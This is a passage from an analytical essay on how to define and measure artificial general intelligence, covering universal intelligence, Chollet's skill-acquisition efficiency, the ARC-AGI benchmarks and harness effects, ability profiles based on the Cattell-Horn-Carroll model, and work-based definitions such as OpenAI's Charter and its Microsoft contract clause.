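No program can calculate K for every string of symbols. If one could, we could write another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it prints would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, we can find a short description of an environment but can't always rule out a shorter one.

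Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare intelligence with randomness, which no fixed list of tests can capture, and think it is better to define the ideal and accept imperfect tests. Their approach is the opposite of Bridgman's, since nobody can carry out the operation their definition describes.

One could still estimate universal intelligence by running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run, which makes it computable. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

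### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter treat this as a minor problem. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it first reads a translator, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. They expect this length to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so a difference of only 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

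For example, we could build a machine that sets up the chess environment whenever a program starts with 0. If the program starts with 11, the machine runs the rest as the original machine would. The new machine is still universal. Chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of one half, while every other environment needs two more bits, so its weight falls to a quarter of what it was.

With these weights, the chess program scores 0.45 and the learner 0.039, so their order has reversed though neither agent has changed. The same would happen with any number of environments. Under the original machine the weights add up to at most 1, so under the new one the weights of all environments except chess add up to at most one quarter. The chess program therefore ranks above every agent that earns nothing at chess, including one that is perfect at everything else.

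This machine is contrived, because chess is built into it. But to exclude contrived machines, we need a standard of simplicity that doesn't depend on the machine, and K was supposed to provide that standard. It would be more practical to calculate approximate scores with several ordinary programming languages and trust only the rankings that hold in all of them.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

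Universal intelligence doesn't depend on how an agent acquired its abilities. An agent whose programmers have stored a good strategy for each of a million environments scores at least as well in those environments as an agent that has to work the strategies out. The AI researcher François Chollet rejected this way of measuring intelligence. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes his distinction between intelligence as a process and skill as the product of that process.

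The definition uses four quantities. The scope is the range of tasks considered. Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are the knowledge a system has before it starts learning, and experience is the practice it gets. In outline, Chollet divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience for each task the system learns to do well enough, and averages the results over the scope.

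Suppose two chess programs play equally well, but one needed 10,000 practice games and the other 100 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first learned roughly 10,000 times as efficiently. With unlimited practice, even a very crude learner would become strong, since it could record how every move in every position turned out and repeat whatever worked. Its strength would then mostly reflect how much it had practised. Programmers can also supply skill directly by writing in good openings and endgames.

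Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Under Chollet's definition, Deep Blue's victories at ordinary chess are therefore little evidence of its intelligence.

People can also learn efficiently without being very able yet. A child may learn a language faster than an adult and still be unable to do most of what the adult does. Legg and Hutter see the disagreement over whether to measure efficient learning or present ability as one about how much time an agent should have before we judge it. *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that efficient learning is all there is to intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems right, since a doctor who already knows how to treat a patient is more useful than one who could learn to do so unusually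 quickly.

Priors are also hard to measure. Nobody can quantify what evolution has given people or what a language model has absorbed from the internet. Chollet's tests deal with this by requiring only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that things can be counted.

### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

The first of these tests, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019. Each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Each grid is at most 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by letting every object fall to the bottom or by erasing everything except the largest shape. The system has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rule changes from task to task, so memorising old answers should not help.

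In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by using a very large amount of computation. ARC-AGI-2, released the following year, kept the grid format but made the rules harder to find by brute force. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of its tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, a difference that accuracy scores alone don't show.

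The second version lasted about a year longer. *Results*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% on the first version and 89.2% on the second in June 2026. By November GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on the second. Competition entrants had to work without the internet, but on 4 December the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with open-source AI, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

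ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid, takes an action, sees what changes, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases a system's score on how few actions it needs, treating the number of actions as a single stand-in for data, time, computing power and risk. The score on each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to system actions, up to a maximum of 100%. If a person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

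At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 0.25%. All three had been among the best in the nine-model imitation experiment. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. The table shows selected results. The harness is the software around a model that gives it the task and stores its memory. The standard harness is the same for every model, while the provider's harness uses memory features that the developer designed for its model.

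| Model | Listed in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard scores for the last three models. Astra did much better than an ordinary player. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, with its provider's memory features, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. It also invented a shorthand for keeping track of the games, such as "extend8 to3" for moving a coloured mechanism. OpenAI has estimated that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games,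 which is plausible because, according to The Decoder, the scoring standard is the second-best of ten first-time players.

### Practice that the score leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a new game, but not the practice it had before. Chollet's definition counts both. A model trained on thousands of similar games may need very few actions in the next one, just as the heavily trained chess program needs no further practice to play well.

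There is some evidence that this has happened. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 but gained much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the familiar kind. The test cannot show what Anthropic trained on, and one game is weak evidence, but outsiders need to know about such training to apply Chollet's definition.

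The grid puzzles have a similar weakness, because a narrow system can score well on some of them. Cognizant trained a small model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC data. After about four hours of training and testing on one chip, it had solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and it could not write a sentence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this family may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence, and Cognizant's model is a good example. A high score is more informative when the system can also do many other things.

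### What the harness adds

The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations instead of losing them.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. In the official harness, the model lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. It also lost the oldest parts of that record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also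 play badly, even if they could learn quickly.

The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained far from a perfect score with the same two features. Astra also did much better than Sol on the standard harness, scoring 62.7% against 7.8%. But comparing 7.8% with 99.9% would be misleading, because both the model and its memory changed.

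Memory seems to have improved Astra's score more than longer reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", but only 62.7% with the standard harness at the highest setting.

A harness can also contain the answer to the problem. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software that people built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet therefore excludes harnesses that people made for the benchmark but accepts general features that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. These features may differ between providers, which Chollet considers acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

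This distinction is sensible, and it makes 99.9% the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, who kept their own memories while they played. That figure measures the model and its memory software together. The standard harness is better for comparing models under the same conditions, though it favours those that write good notes. The choice of harness can reverse a ranking, as the choice of reference machine can. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard harness, but loses by 97.7% to 100% when each has its provider's memory features.

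The Generalized Turing Test has the same ambiguity. A language model with a better memory is formally a different agent, so a result such as A ≥ B applies to two complete systems and could change if either were given new software.

### What ARC Prize concluded about AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike much of life.

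The foundation had, however, expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games, a prediction that failed within six months. It is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and Faisal reports that the new version will test whether systems can create new ideas rather than apply known ones. Each version tests for something that people can still do and machines can't. A high score therefore shows only that machines have closed that gap, although a low score can show that a system is not yet AGI by the foundation's definition.

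### A fast learner that is a poor mimic

Suppose system L masters an unfamiliar game in 20 actions where a typical person needs 40, but writes in the same clipped style whatever anyone asks of it. System B talks charmingly and mimics people very well, but needs 400 actions to master the game. If 40 actions is the human standard, L gets the full ARC-AGI-3 score for that game and B gets (40/400)<sup>2</sup>, or 1%. L is also more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided that B did not start with less knowledge. L has higher universal intelligence too if it learns this quickly in most simple environments, because it starts collecting rewards sooner.

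In the Generalized Turing Test, B immediately notices L's style. If B accepts other Bs in 95% of conversations and L in 5%, then

*d*(L,B) = ½ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45,

and L fails. The reverse test depends on what L asks. If it describes a new game and counts its partner's moves, it will expose B, and the two systems remain unranked. But if L only makes small talk, B can copy its clipped style. Suppose L accepts other Ls in 95% of conversations and B in 90%. B's imitation then gives L an advantage of only 0.025, so at ε = 0.05 the test ranks B as strictly more intelligent.

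One could defend this result by saying that mimicry is a skill, and that a fast learner should pick it up after meeting an example of B. If L still can't, it has a gap in its abilities. Many people can do impressions, so L would not be AGI by ARC Prize's definition. But Chollet's definition would count this as a failure on one task among many.

The Generalized Turing Test uses only one environment, in which an agent is rewarded for passing as B. Universal intelligence includes this environment but would hardly count it, because any program that describes it has to include B itself. Even if B could be compressed to a million bits, the environment's weight would be about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>.

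## General intelligence as the range of human mental abilities

People are the one undisputed example of general intelligence, so another way to define AGI is to list people's mental abilities and check whether a machine has them all. Psychologists have spent more than a century listing these abilities and devising tests for them. A machine taking these tests does not have to imitate a person, and a convincing manner will not make up for poor reasoning.

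### Where the list comes from

Psychologists find these abilities by giving many tests to many people and calculating how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. They then use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities, or factors, that would explain the correlations.

Suppose two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.64, and so do two tests of mentally rotating shapes, but a vocabulary test and a rotation test correlate at only 0.32. Two factors, verbal and spatial ability, could explain this. If each test correlates at 0.8 with its own factor, two tests of the same ability should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two factors correlate at 0.5, tests of different abilities should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. Since the two factors are correlated, a more general ability may influence both.

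The best-known result of this work is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes it as having three levels, with general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

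Factor analysis can detect only abilities in which people differ. If every adult could recall yesterday's lunch perfectly, they would all get the same score on a test of it, so the scores would correlate with nothing and no factor would appear. A machine might still lack that ability, so a list of abilities based on human test scores may leave out something a mind needs.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

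*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and Song's co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. The team took ten broad abilities from that model and gave each 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI. They left out physical abilities, such as touch and movement, because they wanted to measure only the mind.

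| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
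| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
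| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's most serious weakness was long-term memory storage. It could not, for example, summarise the ending of a novel a user had shown it the day before. It also scored zero on several narrower abilities, including visual reasoning, avoiding invented facts and seven of the ten speed tests.

The Generalized Turing Test could not have revealed the memory problem, because the agent has only one conversation and the result does not depend on whether it remembers that conversation afterwards.

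*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the ten-part list with preventing a common trick, in which a developer looks at a model's results and then declares that only its strong subjects count. The list prevents this because psychologists fixed its structure in advance. The paper also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether a system may rely on a person's prompts or must show its abilities unprompted.

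The scores also involve judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but supply no automatic test, and they expect different people to produce their own estimates. They acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. On that scale, a system with full marks for every kind of reasoning and none for sensing and moving would score 50%.

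### An average or the weakest ability

Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The table compares three hypothetical systems, with each ability scored out of 100.

| System | Marks | Average | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90 in all ten abilities | 90 | 90 |
| Forgetful | 100 in nine, 0 in long-term memory storage | 90 | 0 |
| Feeble | 10 in all ten abilities | 10 | 10 |

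Even and Forgetful have the same average, but only Even could work on a project for a month without a daily reminder of what the project was. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example and say that a system like Forgetful would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

Judging by the weakest ability fixes this problem, but Feeble now ranks above Forgetful, even though Forgetful is far more useful for almost any task that can be done in a day. Fourati (2025) also notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that such a score would ignore progress in every ability except the weakest.

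Fourati's compromise uses the generalised mean. For *n* abilities with scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, it is

M<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters. At *p* = 0, where the formula itself breaks down, mathematicians use the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 57%, one point less than the figure Fourati used.)

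These numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of what to substitute for a score of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% of full marks instead gives about 39%, even though no test could distinguish the two levels of memory. Fourati supports the 24% by comparing it with GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but models have since passed 95% on that benchmark, so the match may have been a coincidence.

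The choice between an average and a minimum matters less for recognising AGI than for measuring how close a system is to it. An average of 100 is possible only if every ability scores 100, so the two measures give the same result at the definition's own threshold. They can give different results at a lower threshold, such as 90. A minimum for each ability then seems better than an average, because the claim is that the system covers the whole range. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses this kind of rule, with a separate threshold for every family of abilities.

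Requiring a minimum score in every ability can be too strict. A deaf adult would get very few points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but this comparison fits only abilities that many tasks depend on. The ability to retain new memories seems to be one of these. For most of the others, we would need evidence about which tasks depend on them.

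### Models released in 2026

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, the AGI Society found that testers had evaluated GPT-6 Astra on reasoning, browsing, software engineering, science and professional work, but not on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

The best-known advances of 2026 would have added little to the score. GPT-5 lost only three points for on-the-spot reasoning, the category that includes ARC-AGI puzzles, so full marks there would have raised its total from 57 to 60. In September OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even if it is correct, it would add no points, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. The largest possible gains are in memory, vision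 and speed.

The result for memory may depend on the harness, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that hide a missing ability, such as keeping a whole project in a model's working memory because it can't store anything permanently. A tester who accepted saved notes as memory could give the same product several more points than one who didn't.

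### Levels of performance and generality

Google DeepMind has proposed two frameworks. *Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, grades a system's performance separately from its generality. Shane Legg, who had earlier devised the formula for universal intelligence with Hutter, was a co-author. The table lists the levels with some of the paper's 2023 examples.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow system | General system |
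|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

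This explains some disagreements about whether AGI has arrived. When Agüera y Arcas held that language models were already AGI, he was describing the framework's Emerging AGI, while many other definitions correspond to Competent AGI.

To reach a level, a general system has to meet the standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues did not specify what share counts as most, saying only that it would probably be very high but below 100%. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on 85 of 100 tasks and fails the other 15. It would be a Virtuoso AGI if the required share were 80%, but would not even qualify as Emerging if it were 90%.

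Another criticism, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality in levels, one of which requires a system to operate successfully across most human cognitive domains. This removes the sharp boundary between narrow and general, but somebody still has to decide how to divide human thought into domains.

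### Ten faculties measured against people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, written for Google DeepMind by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, again including Legg and Morris, listed ten mental faculties in March 2026. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

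This list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues, although both come from research on people. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10 points in their 2025 definition, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also treat social cognition as a faculty of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across other abilities and give only 2 points to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. A socially inept system would therefore lose much more under Burnell and colleagues' framework.

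Testing a system has three stages:

1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and have an independent party to check them.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education attempts the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools.
3. The testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

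Burnell and colleagues do not combine the percentages into one number. A system that scores below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. They write that a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half may consist of different people for each faculty.

The standard is also hard to meet. If the ten scores follow a bell curve and each pair correlates at 0.5, as in the earlier example, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If the scores did not correlate at all, only one in 1,024 would be. A machine that passed would have more even abilities than most people do.

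A system's percentile also depends on whom it is compared with. *Levels of AGI* uses adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that translates Finnish is compared with people who know Finnish. Burnell and colleagues compare it with educated adults in general, most of whom don't know the language. The same translation could be below average among people who know Finnish and close to the top among educated adults.

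Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for hypothetical systems, because good tests did not yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to create these tests.

### Abilities that go together in people

Human intelligence tests can be short because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. An employer can reasonably assume that a candidate who solves hard equations will also remember this morning's meeting. The same assumption would have been wrong for GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

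Mineault and Griffiths (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that this unevenness comes from training, because models improve quickly where data and measures of success are plentiful and slowly where they are scarce. Much of what the brain does leaves little trace in the text and images people produce, so models have little to learn it from.

Defenders of the approach can reply that it doesn't rely on the human pattern, because Hendrycks and colleagues test each narrow ability separately and so don't have to assume that a good mathematician has a good memory. They also cite research showing that many abilities of AI systems rise with the amount of computation used in training. That research shows that larger models tend to be better at many things, but not that any one model is equally good at all of them. If every model were excellent at mathematics and poor at remembering, and larger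 models were slightly better at both, the two abilities would still correlate across models.

In January 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues) expresses each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and defines the model's "jaggedness" as the spread of these numbers. In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, which gives a jaggedness of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average in both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and had a lower jaggedness of 0.91.

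The example covers only two tasks and compares Gemini with a different group of people on each. The mathematics figures come from a competition for strong school students, so a comparison with ordinary adults would have given Gemini a larger lead and a higher jaggedness. Low jaggedness doesn't indicate ability, since a system that performed equally badly on every task would have a jaggedness of zero.

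Testing each ability separately answers the objection only for the abilities tested. A person who passes a set of intelligence tests can probably also do many things the tests leave out, but we have much less reason to assume this of a machine.

### Questions that leak into training data

Many psychological tests are decades old, and books and websites describe how they work. A model trained on these descriptions may answer from memory where a person would have to think. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise testers to reword questions or write similar new ones. They also define each ability by describing the task, so that testers can replace a set of questions once it has leaked.

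Private tests, which Burnell and colleagues prefer, are better protection. But they don't stay private indefinitely, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. Neither method detects whether a model has practised on similar puzzles, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Testers can reduce this problem by adding new kinds of task, but then they have to test a new sample of people each time.

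### Whether people are generally intelligent

All these definitions treat humans as the model of generality. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that this is a mistake. He imagines a customer who tries a new "human-level" AI and finds that it can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number, to which the makers reply that most people can't either.

Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet this standard, because computers can do things that no unaided person seems able to learn, such as telling from a retinal photograph whether somebody smokes. He concludes that AGI would far exceed human ability and be equal to superintelligence.

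By this definition, however, a machine with finite memory might never qualify, since a larger machine could always learn something the smaller one could not. The definition describes an ideal, and nobody could use it to recognise general intelligence in a real system.

Yampolskiy takes one example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in a baby and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would no longer arrive side by side. LeCun argues that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex is built for input in which neighbouring signals belong together, and that human vision seems general only because its usual input has this structure.

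In late 2025 LeCun made the same case on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that the term means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. He said it is an illusion that our intelligence is general. As an example, he said people play chess badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

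Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain's architecture, like that of today's large AI models, could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

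LeCun is mostly describing what people can do with the brains and lifetimes they have, while Hassabis is mostly describing what a brain could learn without those limits. Hassabis's theoretical argument is too broad, because it also applies to an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory, which could compute anything computable but which nobody considers generally intelligent. His point about chess is stronger. People have taught themselves an enormous variety of things that evolution never prepared them for, far more than any other animal has.

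LeCun's objection does not defeat a definition that openly takes human beings as its standard. If "general" means covering the human range, people are general by definition, and the objection is only to the word. But the objection does limit what such a definition can show. Burnell and colleagues note that AI systems already have some abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Under a human standard, a machine would get no credit for even a hundred such abilities, but would lose points for being unable to keep time with a drum.

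## General intelligence as the ability to do paid work

An employer usually cares much more about whether a job gets done than about whether the worker's mind resembles other people's. A definition of general intelligence based on paid work therefore needs no list of human faculties, and it counts any unusual ability of a machine that somebody would pay for. The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

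The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar test in 2005. His "employment test", meant to replace Turing's game, is passed by a machine that is able, at least potentially, to do the jobs that people do for pay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes this as even more demanding than asking a robot to earn a university degree. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a machine without a body would fail.

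### Decisions behind the wording

Before anyone can measure whether a system meets the Charter's definition, they have to decide what several of its words mean.

"Outperform" could mean doing better work, or doing it faster or more cheaply. The standard also depends on which humans the system has to beat. No person outperforms others at most kinds of work, since an excellent surgeon may be a poor roofer. If the system has to beat specialists in each occupation, AGI would have a far wider range of abilities than any human. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition more leniently, as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". Under this version, the system only has to match a human, and physical work such as roofing is excluded.

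"Economically valuable" presumably excludes raising one's own children, which is valuable but unpaid. The measure also depends on prices, which fall when machines take over. Suppose an economy pays $100 billion a year for work, and a system learns to do $60 billion of it better than people. If competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%, to $6 billion, and the remaining work is still worth $40 billion, the system does only 6/46, or 13%, of economically valuable work, though it is no less able. Using prices from an earlier date avoids this, but the list of work then becomes outdated. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was already shifting as AI use grew.

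It is unclear how much help a "highly autonomous" system may have. Someone has to choose the task, explain it and check the result, and a system that needs new instructions every ten minutes may save very little labour. In *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), Brockman and Sutskever set a weaker requirement, writing only "automated systems". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a definition that does not mention work, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

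The Charter defines AGI as "systems", in the plural. Read literally, this would include a thousand narrow programs that each excelled at one occupation and together outperformed people at most work, although none of them would be general.

### One system and three ways of counting

"Most" needs a unit. Suppose a town has 100 workers in four occupations, and each occupation consists of ten tasks.

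| Occupation | Workers | Wage per worker | Tasks the system does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 20 | $150,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Accountant | 10 | $120,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Nurse | 30 | $60,000 | 4 of 10 |
| Cleaner | 40 | $30,000 | 0 of 10 |

The system passes if we count tasks, because it does 24 of the 40 (60%) better than people. It fails if we count jobs, because it can do the whole job of only 30 of the 100 workers. It passes if we count wages, because those 30 workers earn $4.2 million of the town's $7.2 million (58%).

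The verdict based on wages is also fragile. If the system could not do one of the accountants' tasks, such as calming an angry client, it could no longer do their whole job. Its share of wages would fall to 42%, while its share of tasks would hardly change. If only desk work counts, the original system can do all of it.

### A definition in a contract

These choices had financial consequences for Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The companies' contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a repost of an item from The Verge, the contract defined AGI almost exactly as the Charter does, but used the singular "a highly autonomous system". A collection of narrow programs would therefore not have qualified.

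If OpenAI built such a system, Microsoft could lose access to its technology. Fortune reported that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had built one. According to Futurism's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed to it because it was so far behind in AI in 2019. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, so such an agent probably would not have met the contract's definition.

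Under a later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, from 2023, AGI would reportedly count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a summary of a report by The Information, which cited documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit threshold as an addition to the Charter's definition, not a replacement for it. Neither company had published the agreement.

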